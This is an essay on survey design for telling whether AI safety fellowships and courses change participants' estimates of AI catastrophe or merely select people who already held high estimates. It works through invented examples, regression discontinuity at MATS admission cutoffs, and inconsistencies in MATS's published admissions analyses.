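# Surveying applicants to AI safety fellowships and courses to separate selection from belief change

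## Selection or persuasion: the question the surveys address

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm. Newcomers often enter it through fellowships, project camps and courses, many of which turn applicants away. Alumni of these programmes probably rate an AI catastrophe as more likely than most people do. The programmes may have persuaded them, or they may have already held this view, applied because of it, and been admitted partly because of it. Researchers can estimate how much each explanation accounts for by asking applicants how likely they think a catastrophe is before admissions decisions are known, then asking both admitted and rejected applicants again later.

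The answer affects how much weight a poll of AI safety researchers deserves as evidence about the risk. If people raise their risk estimates after weeks of close study, that is at least weak evidence about how strong the arguments are, although the people around them may also have influenced them. If their estimates were already high when they applied, a poll of alumni mostly reflects who chose to apply.

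### The number in question

A catastrophe estimate is the probability a person gives to a defined AI catastrophe by a stated date. Someone might put a 15% chance on AI causing human extinction before 2100. People use the term p(doom) in conversation for a looser version of this number. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people with the same view of the future can therefore give different numbers.

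Researchers therefore spell the event out. The most often borrowed wording comes from Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked some of them how probable it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This version gives no date, so it falls short of the definition above. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that their answers ranged from 0% to 100%. When answers vary this much, a few very worried or very relaxed people can shift a small group's average a good deal.

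Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer, puts his own figure at 10% to 20%, but has also said that anyone who offers such a probability is making a wild guess. He may be right, but the surveys are meant to find out what people believe and what led them to believe it, which is possible even if nobody's estimate is a good forecast.

### Three kinds of programme

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a research fellowship in which each fellow works full-time on a project for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, and meets a mentor for at least an hour a week. The cohort of June to August 2026 was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to the programme's page *Summer 2026*. The current cohort began on 28 September and runs for ten weeks, and fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

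AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which participants form teams and work for three months on projects picked by the organisers. The 2026 edition runs from January to April. Each participant commits to at least 10 hours a week. An events listing, Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*, lists 27 public projects for 2026. The camp's organisers reported 32 projects and 405 applications for the previous edition.

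BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses that take 25 to 40 hours each, and has trained over 10,000 people since 2022. Most people start with *AGI Strategy*, a free 25-hour course spread over either five days or five weeks. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Students read and write on their own for three hours at a time, then join about eight others for a two-hour online discussion with a facilitator.

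A MATS fellow puts in roughly 400 to 480 hours, a camp member 120 or more, and a student on BlueDot's first course 25, but more hours don't necessarily mean a larger change in beliefs. A MATS fellow may spend nearly all of those hours on a narrow technical problem, while BlueDot's students spend theirs on how AI development could turn out and what might go wrong, which is much closer to the subject of a catastrophe estimate. An effect found in one programme is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

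### Where a gap could come from

Suppose alumni of a programme give higher estimates of the probability of catastrophe than outsiders, meaning people of similar age, education and occupation who never applied. Four things could contribute to the difference.

Self-selection is the difference in beliefs between applicants and comparable people who do not apply. BlueDot more or less encourages it by describing its intended student as someone who has read some essays, watched the talks and doubts that "the people building AGI have a serious plan for making it go well". Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to spend 25 hours on a course, let alone a summer on a fellowship.

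A survey at a public event at Harvard University gives some idea of how large the effect of self-selection can be. Before the event began, the organisers asked the audience to estimate AI existential risk, using a question adapted from Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers. The mean answer was 50.5% and the median fell in the 40% to 60% band, compared with a median of 5% among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to the audience having chosen to attend, but also to changes in the question's wording, the use of bands rather than exact figures, differences between the two populations, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. The share due to self-selection alone is therefore unknown. However, applying for a fellowship takes far more effort than attending an event, so self-selection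 may be stronger among fellowship applicants.

Admission selection is the difference in baseline beliefs between all applicants and those the programme admits. An applicant's baseline is the estimate they record before knowing the decision. Admission selection can arise even if reviewers never see these estimates, because reviewers who favour experience in the field, or a warm reference from someone who works in it, will tend to pick people who have already been exposed to its concerns. The difference can be larger when a programme admits a smaller share of its applicants. MATS, for example, made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort.

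People also change their minds for reasons unconnected with any programme. Applications for MATS's winter 2027 cohort closed on 6 September 2026, and the cohort starts on 19 January 2027. According to Axios, AI researchers said publicly on 8 September that there was some chance of AI killing off humanity within a decade, and the warning became national news. An applicant who estimated that chance on the closing date would be exposed to more than four months of such news before meeting a mentor, and so would the applicants MATS rejected.

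The programme effect is only what remains, which is the difference between a participant's later belief and what they would have believed without the programme. It could be negative, since a fellow who spends ten weeks on safety methods that turn out to work might well finish less worried about AI.

### An invented example

This table uses invented figures for a programme that admits one applicant in ten. Each figure is one group's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

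| Group | At application | A year later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 8% | not asked | |
| All applicants | 20% | about 23% | about 3 |
| Admitted | 29% | 35% | 6 |
| Rejected | 19% | 22% | 3 |

A year on, the alumni stand 27 points above the outsiders' original 8%. That gap splits into three steps:

35 − 8 = (20 − 8) + (29 − 20) + (35 − 29)

27 = 12 + 9 + 6

The first 12 points are self-selection and the next 9 are admission selection, so 21 of the 27 were in place before teaching began. The last 6 are later change, which combines the programme effect with change that would have happened anyway.

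Separating those two requires a number that is not in the table. Let Y₁ be the estimate a participant gives a year later, and Y₀ the estimate the same person would have given that day without having taken part. The programme effect is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe Y₀, the counterfactual, because the person did take part. The admitted group's average Y₁ is 35%, but the table is equally consistent with several values for their average Y₀. If it is 32%, the programme raised estimates by 3 points on average. If it is 35%, the programme had no average effect. If it is 27%, the programme raised estimates by 8 points, more than the whole change visible in the table.

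The rejected applicants moved 3 points without the programme, so 32% is a natural first guess for the missing number. Whether it is a good guess depends on how similar the two groups were.

### Why the simpler surveys go wrong

The easiest approach for an evaluator is to survey alumni and compare their average with a figure for outsiders. In the example, this gives a gap of 27 points, most of which is selection. If the evaluator surveyed outsiders afresh a year later, and the year's news had shifted their views too, the gap would be smaller but no easier to interpret. The alumni who respond also may not be representative. MATS received 123 replies to a 2025 alumni survey, mainly about careers, and cautions that those who opted in lean heavily towards the engaged and the successful. An evaluator who collected catastrophe estimates this way might hear mostly from alumni who were worried enough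 to take a job in the field.

Asking alumni whether the programme changed their minds does not solve the problem, because they cannot observe Y₀ any more than the evaluator can. Someone who read three alarming papers during a fellowship may credit the fellowship with changing their mind, but might have read the same papers at home. MATS treats its alumni's accounts of what the fellowship did for them as subjective views, not controlled estimates, and the same caution applies to accounts of changed beliefs.

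Surveying participants before and after the programme is an improvement, because comparing each person with their own baseline removes both kinds of selection. In the example, this gives an estimate of 6 points. But that estimate is correct only if participants would not have changed without the programme, and the rejected applicants changed by 3 points. In a year of frightening news, this method counts the effect of the news as an effect of the programme. It can also miss a real effect. If the news raised everyone's scores by 3 points while the programme calmed participants and lowered theirs by 3, a before-and-after survey would find no change.

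Comparing admitted with rejected applicants a year later looks most like an experiment, because both groups chose to apply, which removes self-selection, and both lived through the same news. The gap is 13 points (35% against 22%), but 10 of those points were already there at baseline, when the admitted stood at 29% and the rejected at 19%, so most of the gap reflects whom the programme picked. (The figure for admission selection is 9 rather than 10 because it compares the admitted with all applicants, a group that includes them.)

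An evaluator with baselines for both groups can subtract the rejected applicants' change from the admitted applicants' change, 6 − 3, and get 3 points. This is the best of the simple answers and may be correct, but it assumes that the admitted, if rejected, would have changed as much as the rejected did. There are decent reasons to doubt that. The admitted are stronger applicants and perhaps keener, with more friends in the field, and many would have kept reading or found a place elsewhere. In that case, 3 points is too high. But if they started with unusually high estimates, they had more room to drift back down, which would make 3 points too low. Rejected applicants may also take similar programmes. Someone MATS turns down in the spring can be on a BlueDot course by the summer, and any effect of that course is then included in the rejected group's 3-point change, which is supposed to represent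 a year without a programme.

### The full design

A better study would therefore collect more data than any one of these surveys and choose its comparison groups more carefully. Every applicant gives a catastrophe estimate at application, before the decision, and the programme keeps the admission scores it uses to rank them. At the same time, the researchers put the same question to comparable people who have not applied. A year later they ask every applicant again, admitted or rejected. Comparing applicants with outsiders at the start measures self-selection, and comparing the admitted with all applicants at the start measures admission selection. To estimate the programme effect, the researchers compare people who scored just above the cutoff, the score at which the chance of an offer jumps, with near-miss applicants, who scored just below it. A difference of a point or so in admission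 score is a weak guide to how people differ, so the two groups should have similar baseline beliefs and should have changed similarly over the year without the programme. The near-miss applicants' later answers can therefore stand in for the missing Y₀, an approach statisticians call regression discontinuity. Programmes already have much of the necessary data, including applicants' scores and addresses, but an audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes, posted by early September 2026, found none that had published a comparison group of any kind.

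## Asking applicants for a catastrophe estimate

The main thing programmes would have to add to the data they already hold is a question. It should mean the same thing to an applicant in September and to the same person a year later, who may by then have spent months arguing about its terms. Something like this would do:

> What probability do you give to AI causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species, before 1 January 2100? Please give one number from 0 to 100%. Decimals are fine.

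The event is the one Grace and colleagues put to AI researchers. The date and the answer format are additions.

### The event, the date and any condition

A loosely worded question can shift applicants' estimates more than a programme does. Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, asked roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future's value would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. One of the 44 who replied answered 50%, but added that they would say about 15% on a narrower reading. Another of these specialists could not tell whether the phrase included a very good future that fell short of a better one, or only the destruction of the world, and gave an answer in between. If an applicant with the first respondent's views took the broad reading at first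 and the narrow one a year later, researchers would record a fall of about 35 percentage points even though the applicant had not changed their mind.

"Extinction" is fairly clear, but applicants may interpret "disempowerment" differently. One may count only a violent takeover, while another also counts a gradual handover of decisions to machines. A second question about extinction alone would help researchers notice when people have started to interpret "disempowerment" differently than before.

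Bensinger's question also lacked a date, so one respondent could be thinking of 2040 and another of the year 3000. A fixed calendar date works better than "within 20 years", because a rolling window moves forward between the two surveys. The date should also be far off, such as 2100, so that the passing of a year makes almost no difference to the answer. If the date were four years away, someone who puts 2% on each year would say roughly 8% now and 6% a year later, simply because one of those years had passed without a catastrophe.

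Any conditions attached to the question need more care than they usually get. The organisers of the Harvard event told their audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that this may have pushed answers up. A programme survey with the same condition would also miss any reassurance that came from persuading people that governments will step in.

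A more useful condition is that somebody builds advanced AI in the first place. Leaving aside catastrophes caused by weaker systems,

P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI) × P(catastrophe, given advanced AI)

An applicant who sees a 50% chance of advanced AI before 2100, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, should give a catastrophe estimate of 10%. If a fellowship raises the first number to 80% and leaves the second alone, the estimate rises to 16%, even though the fellow has only changed their mind about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Someone can also expect advanced AI and still think catastrophe is unlikely. One of Bensinger's respondents put the risk at about 2% and explained that this did not reflect doubts about artificial general intelligence, to which they gave a 94% chance.

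The unconditional question should therefore stay as the main one, with the two parts as companion items. The two parts need a definition of advanced AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defined it fairly concretely as systems "better at STEM research than the best human scientists".

Three other companion items seem worth including: confidence, prior exposure to the arguments, and career plans. The Harvard organisers measured confidence on a five-point scale from a pure guess to a firm, unchangeable view. The average rose from 2.72 to 3.02 over the evening, and by 0.80 among people who had known little about the subject. A programme could likewise make participants more confident without changing their estimates. Prior exposure belongs in the baseline survey. The Harvard organisers asked about it only after the talk, which could have influenced people's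 answers. For career plans, researchers could borrow a question from ARENA, a technical bootcamp in London, which asks participants to rate out of ten how confident they are that AI safety is the right field for them.

### Points and log-odds

Most people will want the result in percentage points, and they should have it. But points treat a move from 1% to 2% as equal to a move from 50% to 51%, although the first person has doubled their estimate and the second has barely touched it. Log-odds avoid this. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

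L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Going from 1% to 2% changes L by 0.70, and going from 50% to 51% changes it by 0.04.

Log-odds are preferable because evidence multiplies odds. Suppose a fellowship presents an argument that leads everyone who hears it to double their odds of catastrophe. Fellows who started at 1%, 20% and 50% would move to about 2%, 33% and 67%. Each of them moves by the same amount in log-odds, 0.69. In percentage points, they move by about 1, 13 and 17, so an evaluator using that scale might conclude that the argument worked mainly on people with mid-range estimates.

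Log-odds exaggerate differences at the extremes, though. The gap between 0.1% and 1% is 2.31 in log-odds, as large as the gap between 50% and 91%, but few applicants will have thought hard enough for that difference to mean much. An average can also rise on one scale and fall on the other. If one fellow goes from 1% to 4% and another from 60% to 50%, the average falls by 3.5 percentage points but rises by 0.51 in log-odds. Researchers should report both and say in advance which one they will treat as the main result.

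Answers of 0 and 100% have no finite log-odds, and some applicants will give them, as some AI researchers did in the 2023 survey. This isn't a problem for changes measured in percentage points. For log-odds, researchers usually set limits, for instance by treating every answer below 0.5% as 0.5% and every answer above 99.5% as 99.5%. The rule has to cover near-extreme answers too, because if only 0 were raised to 0.5%, an applicant who said 0 would end up above one who said 0.2%. The choice of limit has a large effect on the measured change. If someone goes from 0 to 5%, their log-odds rise by 2.35 with a limit of 0.5%, but by 3.96 with a limit of 0.1%. Researchers should choose the limit before seeing the data and check whether their conclusion holds with a different one.

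Bands would get rid of the zeros, but they lose too much information. The Harvard organisers offered seven, and coded each answer as the middle of its band. A move from 21% to 39% would have counted as no change, and a move from 39% to 41% as a change of 20 points. The lowest band ran up to 5%, so an applicant who quadrupled their estimate from 1% to 4% would also have counted as unchanged. An open number box is better, provided the form fixes the unit and accepts only one number. Bensinger had to guess that two people who typed numbers such as 80 and 15 meant percentages, and he left a third person off his chart for giving ranges.

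### When to ask

The easiest place for the question is on the application form, where almost everyone will answer it. The *Course Intake Form* for an in-person cohort of BlueDot's AGI Strategy course takes about 15 minutes, and one more number would add perhaps a minute. Asking applicants for a probability also has a precedent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *MSFP 2019 participant application*, for a summer fellowship, asked for one in a small puzzle about colours, along with the reasoning. A puzzle of that kind tests whether an applicant can reason about chance, but a catastrophe estimate has no agreed answer, so applicants who see the question on a scored form will wonder which answer the reviewers like.

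The alternative I would put second, asking everyone after the decision, removes much of that worry and creates others.

After admissions decisions go out, rejected applicants may feel less inclined to agree with a safety programme, or to answer its survey at all, and admitted applicants may already have started learning. Carolina Oliveira, then at the bootcamp organisation ML4Good, told Gergő Gaspar that participants agree to do 10 to 20 hours of preparatory work before they arrive. ARENA sends its opening survey only to participants, shortly before the first day. In the latest published round, that was about six weeks after offers went out.

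A separate survey between submission and decision is the best compromise. The researchers send it, keep the answers, and promise applicants that nobody involved in selection will see them. ARENA's schedule appears to leave time for this. Applications for its January 2026 bootcamp closed on 18 October, the coding test opened on 1 November, and decisions went out on 24 November. A survey sent on 19 October could have closed before the coding test eliminated anyone. Fewer applicants will answer a separate survey than a compulsory question, and some will not believe the promise, but the answers should be more honest.

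A programme could also measure the effect of placement by putting the question on the scored form for a random half of applicants and in the separate survey for the other half. If the first half averaged 27% and the second 22%, the scored form would have raised the average estimate by about 5 percentage points, assuming that similar kinds of people answered in both halves.

### What applicants have reason to say

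Applicants have some reason to think that concern about AI will help them get in. BlueDot Impact's *Am I the right fit for BlueDot’s courses?* says the courses suit people who "recognise the potential risks of emerging technologies", and its *Is the AGI Strategy course right for you?* says more than half of applications fail. ARENA selects partly on how likely someone is to pursue AI safety instead of general AI development. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes a form that scored applicants on how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference order.

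Organisers also worry that applicants will say what they think selectors want to hear. Woodside, in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, kept the details of his programme's selection process private to avoid "distortive effects" on later cohorts. ML4Good added a 15-minute interview, partly because applicants can use language models to fake motivation in a written application. Someone who half believes both 20% and 30% can distort a baseline without lying outright, by writing whichever number sounds more committed. Some applicants will understate their estimates instead, and a person who privately thinks 90% may write 50% to avoid looking like a crank. The average distortion is probably upwards, but nobody seems to have measured it among these applicants.

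Suppose an applicant believes the probability of an AI catastrophe is 20% but writes 30% to improve their chances of admission. A year later, with nothing to gain, they honestly write 22%. A before-and-after survey would show their estimate falling by 8 points, suggesting that the programme made them less worried, when their actual belief had risen by 2 points.

The comparison at the cutoff can still be valid despite this, because it is between two groups of applicants. In the invented figures below, everyone just above the cutoff takes part, nobody just below it does, and the true programme effect is 3 points.

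| Average estimate | Just above the cutoff | Just below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| True belief at application | 20% | 20% |
| Stated at application | 30% | 30% |
| True belief a year later | 25% | 22% |
| Stated a year later, if everyone is honest | 25% | 22% |
| Stated a year later, if 3 in 10 rejected applicants still add 10 points | 25% | 25% |

If both groups inflate their baselines equally and are equally honest later, their stated changes are −5 and −8 points, still 3 points apart. Researchers could also ignore the baseline and compare only the later answers, 25% and 22%. Inflated baselines would still bias the estimate of self-selection, because the outsiders had no reason to inflate theirs.

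The last row is more worrying. Rejected applicants who plan to reapply still have a reason to sound concerned. If three in ten of them keep adding 10 points, the group's average rises by 3 and the programme effect disappears from the data. Participants who want an extension or a job in the field may have a similar motive, which would make the effect look too large.

Researchers can reduce this bias by running the follow-up themselves, outside application season, and by asking people whether they intend to reapply. An effect that appears only among people who do not intend to reapply would be suspicious but not conclusive, since the programme may have changed who wants to reapply. Full anonymity would be safer, but it would make a person's two answers hard to link. A code that only the researchers can match to a name provides most of the same protection and keeps the answers linked.

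### Random error and regression to the mean

Even honest estimates are unstable, and an applicant who writes 15% on Monday might well write 25% on Thursday. Many of Bensinger's respondents, who worked on the subject professionally, described their probabilities as uncertain or unstable, or thought they might answer differently after more time on the question.

In a large group these errors mostly cancel out of the average. They cause trouble when someone sorts people by their answers. People who gave very high answers include a disproportionate number who happened to err upwards that day, and their next answers will tend to be lower, which is regression to the mean. In the simplest model, an applicant who first answers x will on average answer

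m + r(x − m)

the second time, where m is the average for all applicants and r, the reliability, is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in belief. Take m as 20% and r as 0.6. Applicants who first said 50% will average 38% the second time, and those who first said 5% will average 11%, although nobody has changed their mind. An evaluator who split participants into the worried and the unworried could easily credit the programme with bringing both towards a moderate view.

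The same thing happens to admitted applicants as a group if reviewers see the estimates and favour high ones. If reviewers never see them and choose on research skill, the errors don't affect who gets in, so they give no reason to expect the admitted group's average to drift back. The problem is smaller near the cutoff either way, because applicants just above and just below it should have similar errors.

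Researchers can estimate r by asking a random subsample of perhaps 200 applicants the question twice, ten days apart, before the decision. If beliefs don't change in between and the two errors are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of answers is r. The same data give the error in a single answer, which is the standard deviation of the differences between people's two answers divided by √2. If that standard deviation is 14 points, the error is about 10. The length of the gap matters because after an hour people will repeat the number they remember, and after two months some will have changed their minds. At the Harvard event, where the two surveys were little more than an hour apart, 61% of people chose the same band both times.

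### Whether asking changes the answer

Asking applicants to estimate the probability of catastrophe may change their later answers. An applicant who has never made such an estimate might read about the subject after being asked, or might feel bound a year later to stand by their first answer. To test for this, researchers can ask a random half of applicants the question at baseline and ask everyone at follow-up. If the two halves' follow-up answers differ by more than chance would explain, the baseline question itself had an effect.

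The drawback is that half the applicants have no baseline. They can still be included in the cutoff comparison, which needs only later answers, but the measures of selection will be less precise. The test also needs many applicants. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and everyone replies, a programme with 2,200 applicants could estimate the effect of asking to within about 2 points. With ARENA's roughly 370 applicants, the margin would be about 5 points, which is probably larger than the effect.

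If asking for an estimate affects participants and rejected applicants equally, the effect cancels out when researchers compare the two groups at the admission cutoff. But it may not affect them equally, since a fellow who wrote 5% in September may listen to the arguments differently as a result. Researchers would then find a different programme effect in the half of applicants they asked than in the half they didn't.

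### What programmes have asked so far

Programmes have surveyed their participants fairly often, but mostly about skills, satisfaction and careers. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* measured success by attendance, students' self-reported understanding, and the number and quality of projects. AI Safety Camp has looked at whether participants went on to do safety research. ML4Good has its participants commit to surveys after the bootcamp, which helps, but the design would need the same commitment from the 110 or more applicants ML4Good rejects each round.

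University courses have also had chances to survey applicants. For Boaz Barak's AI safety course at Harvard, 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 took the course, according to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*. Asking for a catastrophe estimate on that form would have given a baseline for both those who took the course and those who didn't. The table compares the course's closing questionnaires with the surveys that come closest to measuring a change in belief.

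| Source | When people answered | Replies | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside | End | All 63 graduates | Whether the programme made AI safety seem more important | 44 more, 1 less |
| ARENA, January 2026 | Start and end | All 29 participants | Confidence that AI safety is the right field | 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 |
| *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* | End | 35 and 21, from about 70 students | Views of the course and its influence | Comments only |
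| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Before and after one event | 89 matched, from about 180 attendees | Probability of catastrophe, in bands | Mean from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| Field | Before and after a short reading | 111 experts, about 10% of those emailed | Agreement with nine statements | No significant change |

Woodside's figures are weaker evidence of persuasion than they appear, because they omit 41 students who had dropped out before the survey, and because graduates were asked to judge the programme's effect on them, which they could not observe. The response rate among graduates was excellent, since they had to confirm that they had completed the anonymous survey before they could collect their final stipend. Woodside himself thought the course should have included more of the counterarguments.

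ARENA used a better method, asking the same participants at the start and end how sure they were of a career in AI safety. Their rating was already 8.3 when they arrived, as one would expect from a bootcamp that selects for commitment to the field, so it had little room to rise. Earlier cohorts followed the same pattern, going from 7.9 to 8.4 and from 7.7 to 8.4. A person can also become surer of a career in AI safety without becoming more worried about AI, for example by finding that they are good at the work. ARENA also usefully asked participants at the end how accurately they had rated their own knowledge at the start. Roughly equal numbers said too high, too low and about right. A similar question could help researchers find people whose understanding of "disempowerment" had changed.

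At the Harvard course, some students reported more nuanced views on timelines and risks, and others said their overall stance had not changed much. The head teaching assistant had ChatGPT summarise the 21 replies to one of the questionnaires and lightly edited the result, so the published account does not give the number of students in each group.

Only the Harvard event collected a probability before and after, and it was an evening's talk and discussion rather than a fellowship. Of the 35 people who changed band, 29 moved up. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among those who had known little about the subject and fell by an average of 4 among the ten self-described experts, only two of whom changed their answers. If the same held for fellowships, programmes that admit newcomers would change more minds than those that admit people already in the field. However, there was no comparison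 group, and the audience gave their second answers just after hearing Nate Soares, one of the study's two authors, argue that advanced AI threatens extinction, so some people may have moved up a band out of politeness.

Unlike the others, Field's survey has a comparison group. He randomly assigned each expert one of four readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Agreement shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance, and only 87 of the 111 experts got past the reading to the final third of the survey. Each reading took less than five minutes, so this is a weak test of what a ten-week programme might do.

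His results also show why agreement with statements is a poor substitute for a numerical estimate. Before the reading, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the experts agreed with both. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% and keeps hearing others put it at 50% could hold both views without contradiction, and would still hold both after a fellowship that raised their estimate to 10%.

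## How programmes choose among applicants

Comparing applicants just above and below a cutoff requires a programme that scores applicants, offers places mostly by score, and records the exceptions. MATS's summer 2026 cohort (MATS 10.0) comes fairly close to meeting these requirements. MATS filtered applicants first by a central score and then by mentors' rankings, and the rankings seem to provide the more usable cutoff.

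The figures come from 31 linked analyses of MATS admissions, dated 10 May 2026, with no named author. They are hosted on a general hosting service rather than MATS's own website, and nothing on them establishes who published them. The author had data on individual applicants with the names removed, writes about what "we" should change for the next cohort, and thanks a colleague by first name for spotting a bug, which suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the author works for MATS. The notes on method also mention a CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI system probably did part of the work.

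Some of the written conclusions contradict the tables they accompany. For example, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* states in its text that the share of applicants with a bachelor's degree grew, but its table shows the share falling from 44% to 35%. The tables therefore deserve more trust than the text, but they also need to be checked against each other.

### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

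Before this cohort, each stream (a research group led by one or more mentors) reviewed its own applicants. In cohort 10.0 a central review came first. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these totals:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Drew interest from a stream, such as an interview or work test | 519 | 23.6% |
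| Appeared on a stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |
| Went on the waitlist | 63 | 2.9% |

MATS first used a language model to screen each applicant's background, experience and motivation, and removed 212 people who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the rest against written rubrics, which cut 1,187 people, more than any other step. The remaining applicants applied to particular streams, whose mentors ranked the people they wanted. MATS made offers to applicants near the top of these rankings and put the others on a waitlist.

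The number of applicants who reached mentor review depends on the definition. Applicant records list it as a stage reached for 804 people. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* instead counts everyone who had named streams to apply to, which gives 1,059. On the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI models and had 1,683 applicants, the two definitions give 638 and 791. Most of the analyses use the 791, so they may count some people as having reached mentors who never did.

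### The composite score and the ways around it

The score that controlled access to mentors on the empirical track was a weighted average, which MATS calls the composite:

C = 0.50 × m × RS + 0.35 × TE + 0.15 × SS

TE = 0.50 × MLE + 0.30 × SWE + 0.20 × Math

RS stands for research skills, SS for soft skills and TE for technical execution, which combines machine learning engineering (MLE), software engineering (SWE) and mathematics. The multiplier m is 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams they want, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. The composite runs from 0 to 4.

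An applicant who scores 3 for research skills, 3 for machine learning, 2 for software, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills has a technical execution score of 2.9. The same skills give a composite of 2.97 with directly relevant experience and 2.37 with distant experience. Since the streams do AI safety research, the multiplier favours people who have already done similar work, so the composite could select for beliefs even though beliefs are not part of it.

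Scoring applicants with a language model helps a study that compares people just above and just below the cutoff. A human reviewer who knows the cutoff can raise a favourite's score to get them over it, which would make the two groups different. A model scoring against a rubric would not do this, and MATS also set the cutoff after scoring, by taking roughly the top 600 applicants.

Some applicants also advanced by other routes. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 who advanced because they scored in the top 10% on a coding test, and 133 whom MATS added because the language model had recommended them for particular streams. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, selects applicants to his stream separately. Another 14 applicants, all his trainees, failed the central review, but streams ranked eight of them anyway.

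The gate was therefore a fuzzy cutoff, one that raises the chance of getting through without fully deciding it. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides the empirical applicants into fifths by composite:

| Composite | Applicants | Reached mentor review | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 16.4% | 0.9% |
| Second | 337 | 29.7% | 2.7% |
| Third | 337 | 31.2% | 3.0% |
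| Fourth | 335 | 57.9% | 8.4% |
| Highest fifth | 338 | 99.7% | 28.7% |

The author concludes that the lowest three fifths "essentially never reach Stage 3", which is mentor review. In the table, however, about 260 of them did, and they made up a third of everyone at that stage. The exceptions described above cover at most 161 of these people. Some of the other 99 or so may have applied on two tracks and advanced on the second, since the policy and governance tracks had their own composites. According to MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, those composites replaced technical execution with analytical communication. A researcher would have to look for a cutoff in each track separately and record which route each person took.

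### What passing the gate was worth

The gate determined who could compete for a place, and most of those who passed it did not get one. Among the applicants who entered mentor review by the regular route, the author identified the 14 with the lowest composites, and streams ranked none of them. If those 14 really were just above the cutoff, passing it made no difference to borderline applicants. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff could then reveal nothing about the fellowship, because none of them took part.

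Their composites averaged 0.06, which probably does not show where they stood. The 892 applicants whom the gate kept out averaged 1.78, and no gate based on this score would admit the first group and reject the second. The zeros may stand for missing data, since all 2,203 applicants have an empirical composite on file, including 520 who never chose that track. The author also puts the cutoff at 0.00 but describes Nanda's 14 unsuccessful trainees, who averaged 2.12, as clearly below it. The only explanation that makes sense is a miscalculation, perhaps one that took the lowest score of any regular entrant as the cutoff.

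The table of fifths gives a better estimate of how much passing the gate helped. Its shares imply that streams ranked about 28 of the 194 applicants from the fourth fifth who reached review (14%) and about 10 of the 105 from the third (10%). They ranked none of the 892 who did not reach review. On the empirical track, 107 of the 147 ranked applicants received offers. If borderline applicants received offers at the same rate once ranked, passing the gate raised their chance of an offer from zero to between about 7% and 11%.

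If the fellowship raised its fellows' estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, the average estimate among applicants just above the cutoff would be only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than among those just below it. A survey of a couple of thousand people would not detect a difference that small.

The author of the analyses takes a stronger view, that low scorers who did reach the mentors had practically no chance at all. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* covers 575 people at mentor review and divides them into tenths by composite. The text reports near-zero success in the bottom tenths. The table does not bear this out:

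| Tenth of composites | People | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 58 | 19.0% |
| 2nd | 59 | 6.8% |
| 3rd | 56 | 30.4% |
| 4th | 62 | 1.6% |
| 5th | 53 | 28.3% |
| 6th | 61 | 16.4% |
| 7th | 53 | 26.4% |
| 8th | 58 | 27.6% |
| 9th | 57 | 35.1% |
| Highest | 58 | 37.9% |

Only the fourth tenth is close to zero, and the lowest tenth did better than the sixth. The author recommends rejecting everyone below roughly the 30th to 40th percentile, saying this would not drop "anyone who had a real chance". In this cohort, it would have dropped about a quarter of the people in the table whom streams ranked (32 or 33 of 130).

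Something also seems to be wrong with the percentiles. The share of people advancing falls from 17 of 56 in the third tenth to 1 of 62 in the fourth. That drop is too sharp to be chance, and I can think of no reason why mentors would avoid that one band. Another 216 people whom the author counts at mentor review have no percentile. Anyone using the composite to locate a cutoff would first need to go back to the original scores and plot the share of people advancing at each one.

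### Mentors' lists and the waitlist

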